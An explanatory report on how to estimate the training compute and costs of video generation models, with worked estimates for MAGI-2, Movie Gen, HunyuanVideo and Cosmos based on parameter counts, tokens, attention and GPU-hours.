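# Training compute and returns to scale in video generation models

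## What a video model's training budget includes

A video generation model is a neural network that turns a written description, often along with a still image or reference clip, into a new video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compares the company's first video model, Sora, shown in February 2024, to GPT-1, its first language model, describing Sora as the point when video generation began to seem workable. OpenAI attributed some of Sora's new abilities, such as keeping track of an object that passes out of view, to more computing power in training. Developers rarely publish what they spend on that computing power, though figures from ten million dollars to more than a billion circulate.

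It is worth asking how much developers spent to produce those figures' models and what they gain by spending more. The first question is harder than it sounds because people use "the cost of the model" for several quite different sums. Knowing what happens during training helps to tell these sums apart.

### One clip through training

*HunyuanVideo* (Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2024) gives an unusually full account of the process. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, published it with an open video model that has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The paper is two years old, and newer models also generate sound, but the main steps are still the same.

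A clip of 129 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels, a little over five seconds of video, contains about 357 million raw colour values. An autoencoder, a separate network that compresses video and can rebuild it, shrinks the clip fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position. That leaves about 7.6 million numbers, a 47-fold reduction. The compression loses some fine detail, but every later step needs much less compute.

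The next step cuts the compressed clip into latent tokens, small patches that the main network processes as units. If each patch covers two by two positions in one compressed frame, this clip yields 118,800 tokens. A clip of 65 frames at 256 by 256 pixels, the smallest video size Tencent trained on, yields only 4,352. Tencent therefore trained on small, short videos first and large ones later.

Then comes the noise. The training program draws a random number *t* between 0 and 1, fills an array of the same size with random values, and blends the two:

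mixture = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × clip

The mixture is almost all noise when *t* is near 0 and almost the intact clip when *t* is near 1. The main network, a diffusion transformer, receives the mixture, the value of *t* and an encoded caption. (A transformer is a network in which each token can draw on information from every other token.) The network predicts the direction from the noise to the clip, which is the clip minus the noise. The training program made the mixture, so it can calculate the correct answer. It measures the average squared error of the prediction, known as the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Basic training consists of repeating these steps over a vast number of clips and images.

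Each training example needs only one noise level, chosen at random. Because the real clip is available, the correct prediction is known at every level, so one level gives a usable correction, and training covers every level over millions of examples. Generation has no real clip to work from. Many videos would fit a prompt such as "a dog runs on a beach", and a network trained on squared error, given pure noise, predicts something close to their average, which looks like a blur. So the program takes a small step in the predicted direction, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats. Fifty steps is a normal setting for HunyuanVideo. A common technique for making the output follow the prompt more closely runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. Tencent later trained a version that does both in one pass, which made generation about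 1.9 times as fast.

Training on one clip takes a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to work out the corrections, which together require about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Generating a clip of the same size takes fifty forward passes or more. If a developer trained a model on the equivalent of 100 million such clips, generating its customers' first six million videos would take as much arithmetic as the training did. Developers can reduce the number of passes needed to generate a video, but running a popular model can still cost more than training it.

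Video models are trained in stages. Tencent started with low-resolution images, mixed in larger ones, then trained on images and video together at rising resolution, and finished with about a million clips that human annotators had chosen for their appearance and motion. Long clips increase the compute needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Training with Parallelism*, explain that one long video can be too big for a single graphics processor (GPU), so several have to share it. In a system they describe, one training iteration took 40.1 seconds with 16-second videos and 639.5 seconds, about 16 times as long, with 64-second videos.

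A developer does not have to train every part of a video model. The Chinese start-up Sand.ai released *MAGI-2 Preview* in August 2026 with a text encoder and a video autoencoder from Alibaba's openly available Qwen and Wan models. Alibaba paid to train those parts, so Sand.ai's training budget does not include that cost.

### The units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and writers sometimes confuse the two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's public database of AI models, explains that papers often do not report compute in a straightforward way, so outsiders have to work it out.

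Chips can't sustain their advertised speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that training achieves. Nvidia's H800, a chip common in China, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that it runs at 15 to 35 percent utilisation during the main phase of training. At 25 percent, one H800 running for one hour (a GPU-hour) performs about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

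Parameter counts mislead people more than any other number in this field. In an ordinary model every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, many layers consist of parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small router sends each token through only a few. The parameters a token does pass through are the active parameters, and these determine the arithmetic. Sand.ai (2026), in *MAGI-2*, gives its November flagship 480 billion parameters in total but only about 28 billion active ones. Anyone who estimated the training compute from the headline number would be too high by a factor of 17. (The other 452 billion are not free. They take up memory, and Sand.ai writes that it chose its particular design mostly to keep traffic between chips under control.)

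A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, model size or amount of data. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned large model. For HunyuanVideo, Tencent trained image models of seven sizes, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, used the best of them as starting points for video models, and chose 13 billion parameters for the final model partly based on the curves. Whether HunyuanVideo's training compute includes these smaller models depends on whether the total covers development or only the final model.

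### Five sums that reports confuse

The narrowest measure of a training budget counts only the final training run, meaning the run or chain of runs that produced the released model. Epoch AI uses the term this way, excluding the trial runs developers do beforehand to reduce the risk of failure. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. The range is wide, as is typical of such estimates, because MiniMax did not disclose enough for a precise figure.

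R&D compute is all the computing a company uses to develop models, including experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. It is usually several times larger than the compute used for the final training run. According to Denain and Wu, final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public, the shares were 22.6 percent of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3 percent of $216 million (Z.ai). These shares are only a rough guide to video, because all three companies work largely on language models and Denain and Wu stress how few data points they have. Still, a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute seems a reasonable first guess for a video model's final run.

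A training budget also includes data and staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) attributes 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of a few frontier models to research staff, including their equity, 47 to 64 percent to computing hardware and 2 to 6 percent to energy. None of these models generates video, and the breakdown has no category for data, which can take a lot of human work in video. Tencent used a million hand-picked clips and had 60 people judge its model's output on more than 1,500 prompts. ByteDance Seed reports in *Seedance 2.0* (2026) that it brought in experts from advertising and game production to rate narrative and aesthetics.

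Serving cost is the cost of generating videos for users after training. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, separately from the $5 billion it spent on R&D, according to Epoch AI. It shut down Sora in March 2026 because the product consumed too much compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the shutdown as part of a wider cut to "server-intensive" side projects. Neither account separates users' compute from researchers' compute, so the shutdown is little evidence of what Sora cost to train. Customer prices are no better a guide to training cost. Sand.ai charges 15 yuan for a 30-second clip from MAGI-2, about a tenth of what ByteDance charges for the same length from Seedance 2.5, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance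 1/10* (2026). The gap could reflect cheaper serving, thinner margins or a newcomer's low pricing to gain market share.

Finally, the purchase price of a data centre and its chips covers years of use, and one model takes up only part of that time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* therefore counts only the chip-hours each model used, priced at the depreciated cost of the hardware, and adds 23 percent for networking. Cloud rental prices give results about twice as high on average, so even the final run has two defensible prices. A company's total compute commitments are an even worse guide to the cost of one model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which covers research, training and serving across the whole company.

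These sums can differ widely. For example, suppose a company buys a data centre with 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, develops one video model there and values its computing at $2 per H100-hour.

| Sum | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 5 million H100-hours | $10 million |
| R&D compute | 40 million H100-hours, including the final run | $80 million |
| Data and staff | Footage licences, annotators, salaries | $60 million |
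| Serving cost, first year | 60 million H100-hours | $120 million |
| Data centre | Chips, network, buildings, power supply | $1 billion |

This company's model cost $10 million to train, counting only the final run, and $140 million to develop. The company also built a billion-dollar data centre for its video work, so a news report might describe a "billion-dollar video model". That would overstate the cost a hundredfold if readers took it to mean the final run. Adding up the table would count some costs twice, because the H100-hours for research and serving come from chips already included in the data centre's price. Those chips supply 219 million hours a year, and the final run takes about 2 percent of them.

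### Who builds these models, and what they disclose

As of late 2026, the main video model developers are Google (Veo), ByteDance (Seedance), Kuaishou (Kling), OpenAI (Sora, whose product has been offline since April 26), SpaceXAI (formerly xAI; Grok Imagine), the American start-ups Runway and Luma, and Sand.ai. Most reveal very little about training.

Outsiders know very little about how much compute was used to train the leading commercial video models. In a mid-2025 survey of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI listed Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 as probably above that threshold, but marked all three "Speculative" and gave no number for any of them. It reasoned that Meta had reported slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for its own video model, Movie Gen, that viewers preferred Sora and Veo 2, and that OpenAI and Google owned or rented far more chips. This is weak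 evidence, because better output can also come from better data or methods. For Sora Turbo, an early commercial version, Epoch AI elsewhere used a hundredfold range, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI could not rule out that Kling and Seedance had exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. ByteDance's report on Seedance 2.0 opens with features and rankings, and its introduction calls the architecture "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale" without giving a figure. Coverage of Grok Imagine 1.0, such as deeplearning.ai's *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, leads with its low price and quality ranking. Epoch AI judged from quality and available chips that the remaining leading video models, which would include the closed models sold by Runway and Luma, had stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but that judgement is more than a year old.

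Sand.ai is the exception because it has published MAGI-2's total and active parameter counts and the amount of pre-training data, 4 trillion tokens. It has also promised open releases and a detailed technical report. An outsider can make a first estimate of the training compute from the active parameter count and the token count.

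## Estimating compute from model size and training data

The usual rule for estimating a model's training compute, *C*, multiplies its active parameters, *N*, by the number of tokens it processed in training, *D*, and by six:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The rule comes from work on language models, and it carries over to diffusion transformers because they consist of the same kinds of layers. It leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another. This omission barely matters for short texts, but a video clip can contain a hundred thousand tokens, and comparing them can take more compute than everything the rule counts.

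### Why the factor is six

Almost every parameter in a transformer is an entry in a matrix. When the network processes a token, it multiplies each entry by one of the numbers that represent the token and adds the product to a running total. The forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

The backward pass costs twice as much because the training program needs two answers for each parameter. It has to know how the loss would change if the parameter changed, since otherwise it could not adjust it. It also has to know how the loss would change if the parameter's input changed, because that input came from an earlier layer whose parameters need adjusting too. Each answer takes another multiplication and another addition, which brings the total to 6. (Adjusting the parameters takes a few more operations, but the program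 does this only once per batch of clips, so the rule ignores it.)

One training pass of the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo on the 118,800-token clip described earlier takes 6 × 13 billion × 118,800, or about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. An H800 at 25 percent utilisation would take a little under 40 seconds. Multiplying by the fifty or so steps used to generate a video would make the estimate about fifty times too high.

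### From hours of footage to tokens

Developers who disclose anything about their data may give hours or clips instead of tokens. Converting these figures to tokens requires knowing the resolution, the frame rate, the autoencoder's compression and the patch size.

LMSYS's *SGLang-Diffusion* (2026), a post about software for running video models, describes a common case in which an 81-frame clip is compressed to a grid of 21 × 90 × 160 positions. The 90 and 160 are one eighth of the frame's height and width, 720 and 1,280 pixels. The 21 is consistent with an autoencoder that keeps the first frame separate and compresses the other 80 fourfold, to 20. If each patch covers two by two positions, as in HunyuanVideo, each compressed frame yields 45 × 80 = 3,600 tokens, and the clip yields 21 × 3,600 = 75,600.

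At 16 frames per second, this 81-frame clip lasts about five seconds, so an hour of such footage contains about 54 million tokens. At 24 frames per second, the clip lasts 3.4 seconds, and an hour contains about 81 million tokens.

Compression affects the token count more than frame rate does. According to 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026), a visual encoder cuts a 720p image into nearly a thousand tokens, about a quarter of the 3,600 above. That would fit tokens covering 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16. The article also gives a figure of hundreds of thousands of tokens, or even a million, for a few seconds of video, which seems to leave out compression in time. With 900 tokens per compressed frame and fourfold compression in time, five seconds of video take about 27,000 tokens.

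The table converts an hour of footage under several settings. Every row assumes 81-frame clips and fourfold compression in time.

| Frame size | Frames per second | Pixels per token | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 × 1,280 | 24 | 16 × 16 | 81 million |
| 720 × 1,280 | 16 | 16 × 16 | 54 million |
| 720 × 1,280 | 24 | 32 × 32 | 20 million |
| 512 × 896 | 25 | 32 × 32 | 10 million |
| 256 × 256 | 24 | 16 × 16 | 6 million |

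A token count is therefore a poor measure of the amount of footage unless the developer also defines a token. Four trillion tokens would be about 50,000 hours of video under the settings in the first row and about 400,000 hours under those in the fourth.

### What attention adds

Attention is the part of a transformer layer in which tokens exchange information. Suppose a clip has *n* tokens and the network represents each one by *d* numbers (*d* is the model's width). To compare two tokens, the network multiplies their numbers pairwise and adds up the products, which takes about 2*d* FLOP. Comparing one token with all *n* therefore takes about 2*nd*. Blending information from all *n* tokens in proportion to the resulting scores takes another 2*nd*. Together, these operations take about 4*nd* FLOP per token per layer in the forward pass, or 12*nd* including the backward pass. 6*ND* doesn't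 count them because none of them involves a parameter.

A layer of a standard dense transformer has about 12*d*<sup>2</sup> parameters: 4*d*<sup>2</sup> in the matrices that prepare and collect the results of attention, and 8*d*<sup>2</sup> in the feed-forward part that follows. At 6 FLOP each, they cost 72*d*<sup>2</sup> per token. Dividing 12*nd* by 72*d*<sup>2</sup> gives the correction, *n*/(6*d*), and the full estimate becomes

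*C* ≈ 6*ND* × (1 + *n*/(6*d*))

For a clip of 100,000 tokens and a model width of 6,000, the attention correction is 2.8, so total compute is 3.8 times 6*ND*. For a 4,352-token clip at the same width, the correction is only 0.12. Attention compute overtakes parameter compute at 36,000 tokens, which is less than two and a half seconds of the worked example's 720p footage at 16 frames per second. Beyond that point, attention takes up most of the compute, and doubling the clip length quadruples it while only doubling the parameter compute.

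For the same reason, *n* should be an average over clips weighted by their token counts, not a simple average. In a dataset with ten clips of 4,352 tokens and one of 118,800, the simple average is about 14,800 tokens, but most tokens belong to the long clip, where each attends to all the others. The weighted average is about 88,000. At a width of 6,000, the simple average would give a correction of 0.4 instead of the correct 2.4.

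Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, count the operations in an actual video design. (Several of them worked at Kuaishou, which makes Kling.) They needed the count to fit scaling laws to small models. Their training cost per token is

¾ × *N* × (7 + *n*/*d*)

Layers with a second attention step, in which video tokens draw on the caption, have 16*d*<sup>2</sup> parameters. Two of those 16 parts process only the caption's tokens, so a video token passes through 14 of them, and compute per token for very short clips is 14/16 of 6*N*, or 5.25*N*. Self-attention takes the same arithmetic per layer as in the standard design, but the extra parameters make it a smaller share of the total. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 6,000, the formula gives about 3.0 times 6*ND*, compared with 3.8 for the standard layer.

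Yin and colleagues trained a model with 719 million parameters on 140 billion tokens and put the compute at 5.85 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 5.8 FLOP per parameter per token. The plain rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token would have been only 3 percent too high for this run. But the clips had 17 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, far smaller than those commercial models produce.

Some models also restrict which tokens can attend to each other. Sand.ai's earlier model, which *MAGI-1* (2025) describes, generates a video in sequential chunks. If tokens attend only to their own chunk and earlier ones, the average token attends to about half the clip, which halves the attention correction. MAGI-1 accepts sequences of up to 4 million tokens. At a width of 6,000, attention over a sequence that long would take more than fifty times as much compute as the parameter arithmetic, even after halving, so such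 sequences are unlikely to have been typical of training.

### Why sparse models need a larger correction

The formula *n*/(6*d*) assumes a dense model. A more general form divides the attention arithmetic by whatever parameters are active:

correction = 2 × layers × *n* × *d* / *N*

Mixture-of-experts designs usually replace the feed-forward part of a layer and leave attention unchanged. MAGI-2 Preview, the 114-billion-parameter model that Sand.ai released in August, is a good example because its dimensions are public. *MAGI-2 Preview* summarizes the model's technical report, which lists 40 layers, 36 of them sparse, and a width of 3,072. *114B参数、6B激活，Sand.ai刚刚把全球首个千亿MoE视频生成模型开源了* (鹭羽, 2026) reports the same width and number of sparse layers.

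The Preview's main network produces ten-second clips at 512 by 896 pixels. At the flagship's rate of 25 frames per second and 32 by 32 pixels per token, such a clip has about 28,000 tokens. With about 6 billion active parameters, the correction for attention is 1.15 times the compute estimated without it, so including attention more than doubles the total.

In a dense model with the same 114 billion parameters in 40 layers, the width would be about 15,400, and attention over the same clip would add only 30 percent to the parameter arithmetic. Attention takes less compute in the Preview because its width is a fifth of the dense model's, but its parameter arithmetic is 19 times smaller, so attention adds a larger percentage. The Preview's correction would not be unusual for a dense model with 6 billion parameters. An outsider who uses the total parameter count from a headline therefore overstates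 the parameter arithmetic and understates the percentage that attention adds to it. The first error is usually much larger.

### Working through MAGI-2

For MAGI-2 itself, with its 28 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens of pre-training data, the estimate before attention is

6 × 28 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

Using the total of 480 billion parameters would give 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would put MAGI-2 above both Meta's Movie Gen and the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in Epoch AI's survey. The correct parameter count gives less than a tenth of that threshold. *MAGI-2* implies that the Preview was trained on about a third as much data as the flagship, so the plain rule gives about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for the Preview, a fourteenth of the flagship's figure.

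The Preview's published dimensions also allow a check on its headline parameter counts. Each sparse layer splits a token's 3,072 numbers into 12 slices of 256. Every slice has its own router, which picks 6 of 256 small experts, so each token uses 72 of the layer's 3,072 experts. An expert expands 256 numbers to 1,280 and shrinks them again, which takes three matrices in this type of network, or about 983,000 parameters. Multiplying by 3,072 experts and 36 layers gives 109 billion, nearly all of the 114 billion total. The experts that process a given token hold about 2.5 billion parameters, leaving some 3.5 billion active parameters for attention and the other shared parts. The Preview's main network takes up 228 gigabytes, which at two bytes per parameter also gives 114 billion. Anyone can do this file-size check on a model with open weights, even if its developer publishes nothing else.

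Sand.ai has not yet given the flagship's width or number of layers, but the Preview's dimensions can still bound the attention term. At one extreme, Sand.ai kept 40 layers and a width of 3,072 and put all the growth into more or larger active experts. At the other, it enlarged width and depth together until the active parameters had grown 4.7-fold, which makes layers times width about 2.8 times as large. (It could also have added only layers, which would cost more attention still, but that would be an odd way to enlarge a model.)

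Clip length is also unknown, though DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reports that *MAGI-2* generates clips of 4 to 30 seconds. Like the Preview, the flagship adds 1080p detail in a separate upscaling step, so its main network probably also trains on smaller frames. The table assumes 512 by 896 pixels, 25 frames per second and full attention.

| Typical training clip | Tokens | Compute with the Preview's width and depth | Compute with both enlarged |
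|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 11,200 | 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 10 seconds | 28,000 | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 seconds | 84,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 seconds, 16 × 16 pixels per token | 336,000 | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The last row is a pessimistic case. The Preview's code requires frame dimensions in multiples of 16, which is consistent with either token size, though the count of nearly a thousand tokens per 720p image favours the larger one. The row also allows for training on larger frames and for reference material. Users can supply up to 30 seconds of reference video, and if training examples include such material in the same sequence, it can double the number of tokens that attend to one another.

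About 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP seems a fair single estimate of MAGI-2's pre-training compute. The attention term depends on the training mix, since it is smaller for images and short clips than for long clips. Even under the pessimistic assumption about attention, the estimate is well below the one that uses the total parameter count as *N*, so using the total count causes a larger error than ignoring attention.

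DoNews also reports that the new expert design trained about 22 percent faster than an existing alternative, LatentMoE, with the same amount of compute. The speedup saves Sand.ai time and money but does not change the compute estimate, which counts operations regardless of how fast the chips perform them.

### Where the inputs go wrong

The formula is simple enough that most errors come from the numbers people put into it.

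*D* counts every token the model processed in training, including repeats, but a developer may instead report the number of tokens in its dataset. Sand.ai calls its 4 trillion tokens "pre-training data", which could mean either. If 4 trillion is the size of the dataset and training made two passes through it, the compute doubles. Repetition is quite plausible for video models because good footage is scarce and each pass mixes a clip with new noise, so the model never trains on exactly the same example twice.

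**Low resolution and images.** Because training starts with small frames, most clips may never reach the model at full size. If a company says it trained on a million hours of video, that would be 81 trillion tokens at 720p and 24 frames per second, with tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. If nine-tenths of the footage appeared only at 256 by 256 pixels, the total would be 13 trillion, about a sixth as many. An estimate based only on hours of footage can also be too low, because it leaves out images. A billion images at 720p would add 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly as many as MAGI-2's entire pre-training.

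**Separate upscalers.** A second network, the refiner, upscales the output of the Preview's main network to 1,088 by 1,920 pixels. *MAGI-2 Preview* gives the refiner's file size as 14 gigabytes, which suggests about 7 billion parameters, compared with 114 billion in the main network. If all 7 billion are active, the refiner does slightly more work per token than the main network, and a clip at the higher resolution has 4.6 times as many tokens. One training clip would then take about five times as much compute in the refiner as in the main network, even before counting attention. Sand.ai probably trained the refiner on far fewer clips, but the number affects total training compute, and an estimate based on the main network alone leaves out the refiner entirely.

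**Frozen text encoders.** The Preview's text encoder, Qwen3.5-27B, adds little to training compute despite its 27 billion parameters. Sand.ai does not train the encoder, so it needs only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and it processes only the caption, not the video. Excluding attention, a 1,000-token caption would take about 5 percent as much compute as training the main network on a ten-second clip. Encoding each caption once and storing the result reduces this further. Adding the encoder's parameters to the main network's 6 billion active ones would wrongly raise the estimate more than fivefold.

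Sand.ai's 4 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. The company also did post-training, which adjusts the base model towards what users want, but has not said how much. This could have taken little compute if it consisted of a few passes over selected clips, or a lot if the model had to generate complete videos for people or another program to score, because generating each video takes many passes through the network.

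The ratio of total to active parameters varies widely between designs. *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Alibaba's Wan 2.2, which sorts its inputs by how noisy they are, has 27 billion parameters in total and 14 billion active. Estimating compute from the total would overstate it by a factor of 1.9 for Wan 2.2, compared with 17 for MAGI-2 and 19 for the Preview. An outsider therefore has no standard discount to apply to the total when the active count is undisclosed.

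### A closed model with about 200 billion parameters

Suppose a developer keeps its model closed and outsiders learn only that it has about 200 billion parameters. It could be dense, with all 200 billion active, or as sparse as Sand.ai's models, with about 10 billion active. Sand.ai trained the Preview on roughly 1.3 trillion tokens and the flagship on 4 trillion, so 1 to 10 trillion tokens seems a reasonable range. The attention factor in the table is one plus the correction, calculated for a plausible width and depth at each active size. Clip lengths are 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, from the top row down.

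| Kind of model | Active parameters | Tokens processed | Attention factor | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sparse, little data, short clips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1.3 | 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Moderately sparse, medium clips | 50 billion | 4 trillion | 2.0 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Dense, much data, long clips | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 2.3 | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The highest figure is about 350 times the lowest. The lowest is below the compute used for MAGI-2, and the highest is above Epoch AI's figure for Movie Gen. The middle row is a guess with no particular evidence behind it, so it would be a mistake to quote it as an estimate without the other two.

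The active share alone accounts for a factor of 20 in the range, so it is the most useful figure a leak or technical report could add. Knowing it would narrow the range to 20- or 30-fold, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the unknown number of training tokens.

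## Estimating compute from chips and training time

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators*, the technical report on the first Sora, leaves out model and implementation details, so outsiders have no *N* or *D* to multiply. A second method needs neither. It asks how many chips trained the model, how long they ran and how fast they worked:

*C* ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

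Epoch AI illustrates this method with ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed 30 percent utilisation, training used about 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. This preference is harder to defend for video models, because the chips' running time already includes the attention arithmetic, so the hardware method doesn't require clip lengths. For MAGI-2, uncertainty about attention changed the operation-count estimate by a factor of about eight, far more than any plausible error in utilisation would change a hardware estimate.

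### Where the inputs come from

The peak rate comes from the chip maker's data sheet and is the most reliable of the four inputs, provided the figure matches the number format and kind of matrix used in training. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises double these rates for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but training rarely uses such matrices.

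Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. The estimates below use 40 percent, at which one H100-hour performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. This may be too high for video, since Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for Hailuo 02. At 25 percent, every hardware estimate below would be 37.5 percent lower.

Developers may also differ in which operations they count. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic without training the model any further. A developer who counts this extra work will report higher utilisation, and more FLOP, than one who doesn't.

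Developers often report the number of chips in their papers, though usually as a maximum. When they don't, outsiders rely on company statements, press reports or less conventional evidence. For example, Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 partly from satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

Duration is usually the weakest input. Papers often omit it, and a phrase such as "over three months" may include pauses, failed runs and work on other models. Outsiders then have to estimate it. For example, *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) estimates the training compute of VACE, a video creation and editing model, from 200,000 training steps on 128 chips. The time per step is missing, so the paper assumes 10 to 30 seconds, which accounts for the entire threefold range in its estimate of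 70,000 to 210,000 A100-hours.

### Runs with disclosed hardware

A few developers publish nearly all the inputs for this method. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), for instance, lists the chips and chip-days for each training stage, which total 4,160 H200-days. Published data for larger models is less complete, and the table mixes reported figures with calculated ones.

| Model | Chips | Duration | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40 percent utilisation |
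|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaweed-7B | H100s | – | about 600,000 | 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Movie Gen, from a survey | up to 6,144 H100s | – | 1 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Movie Gen, from its training recipe | 1,536 to 6,144 H100s | 19 days (calculated) | 2.2 million (calculated) | 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Cosmos, all models | 10,000 H100s | 3 months | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
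| Cosmos, one 14-billion-parameter model | a fifth of the total (assumed) | – | 4.3 million | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

*Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) gives the figure for Seaweed-7B, a ByteDance model with 7 billion parameters. The survey also puts Cosmos at about 20 million H100-hours and names the 14-billion-parameter version as the representative model, so a reader could easily conclude that this one model took all 20 million.

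*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a family of Nvidia models, meant mainly for developers of robots and self-driving cars. Some are diffusion models and others generate video piece by piece, and Nvidia built each kind in several sizes, so almost certainly no single model used all of the family's training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models*, a table of training estimates, treats 10,000 H100s running for three months as the total for the family and assigns a fifth of it to the 14-billion-parameter diffusion model. That fraction is an assumption. The total also assumes that all 10,000 chips ran without a break, so it is closer to an upper bound than a central estimate.

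The hardware estimate is still precise enough to show that a reported data figure is misleading. Nvidia has said that it trained the Cosmos models on 9,000 trillion tokens. With 14 billion parameters, 6*ND* would then be 7.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about ten times what the cluster could have performed in three months at 100 percent utilisation. So the 9,000 trillion tokens can't be the *D* in the formula. They probably describe the raw collection of 20 million hours of video, from which Nvidia extracted about 100 million clips for pre-training. Each clip lasts at most a minute, so together they hold at most 1.7 million hours.

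### Movie Gen by both methods

The two methods can be compared on Meta's language model Llama 3.1-70B, because Meta disclosed both its training tokens and its GPU-hours. *Compute-intensive models* estimates 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP from 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from 7 million H100-hours at an assumed 40 percent utilisation. The estimates would match if utilisation were about 25 percent, though some of the hours may instead have gone to work that the token count leaves out. A gap of 1.6 times seems about as small as one can expect without a published utilisation figure.

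Meta published enough detail about Movie Gen to count the operations used in training. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 6,144, and lists the number of samples processed at each stage. The largest clips have 768 by 768 pixels and 256 frames. The autoencoder compresses them eightfold in height, width and time, and grouping the result into patches of two by two positions leaves 48 × 48 × 32 = 73,728 tokens. The count below includes the correction for attention from the previous section.

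| Stage | Samples | Tokens per sample | Attention factor | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 1.0 | 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Images and video, 256 pixels | 395 million | 8,192 | 1.16 | 6.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Images and video, 768 pixels | 73.8 million | 73,728 | 2.45 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The total is about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is slightly too high because it counts every sample in the last two stages as a full-length clip, when some were shorter clips or single images. The final stage used three-quarters of the compute, which fits Meta's remark that high-resolution training took most of its FLOP.

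*Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists Movie Gen with 6,144 H100s and "1000k hrs", which presumably means a million GPU-hours, since a million hours of calendar time is 114 years. At 40 percent utilisation, that gives 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than half the count from the published recipe. Completing that recipe in a million GPU-hours would have required the chips to run at 89 percent of their peak rate, and even the high-resolution stage alone would have required 67 percent. The survey's figure is probably rough or partial, and the recipe is the more reliable source.

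The training recipe implies that Meta would have needed about 2.2 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, or between 1.8 million at 50 percent and 3.0 million at 30 percent. Meta used 1,536 chips for the first stage, 3,072 and then 6,144 for the second, and dropped from 6,144 to 4,096 near the end of the third. At 40 percent utilisation, these stages would take 19 days in total. The reported figure of "up to" 6,144 chips is a maximum, and multiplying it by all 19 days would overstate the GPU-hours by about a quarter.

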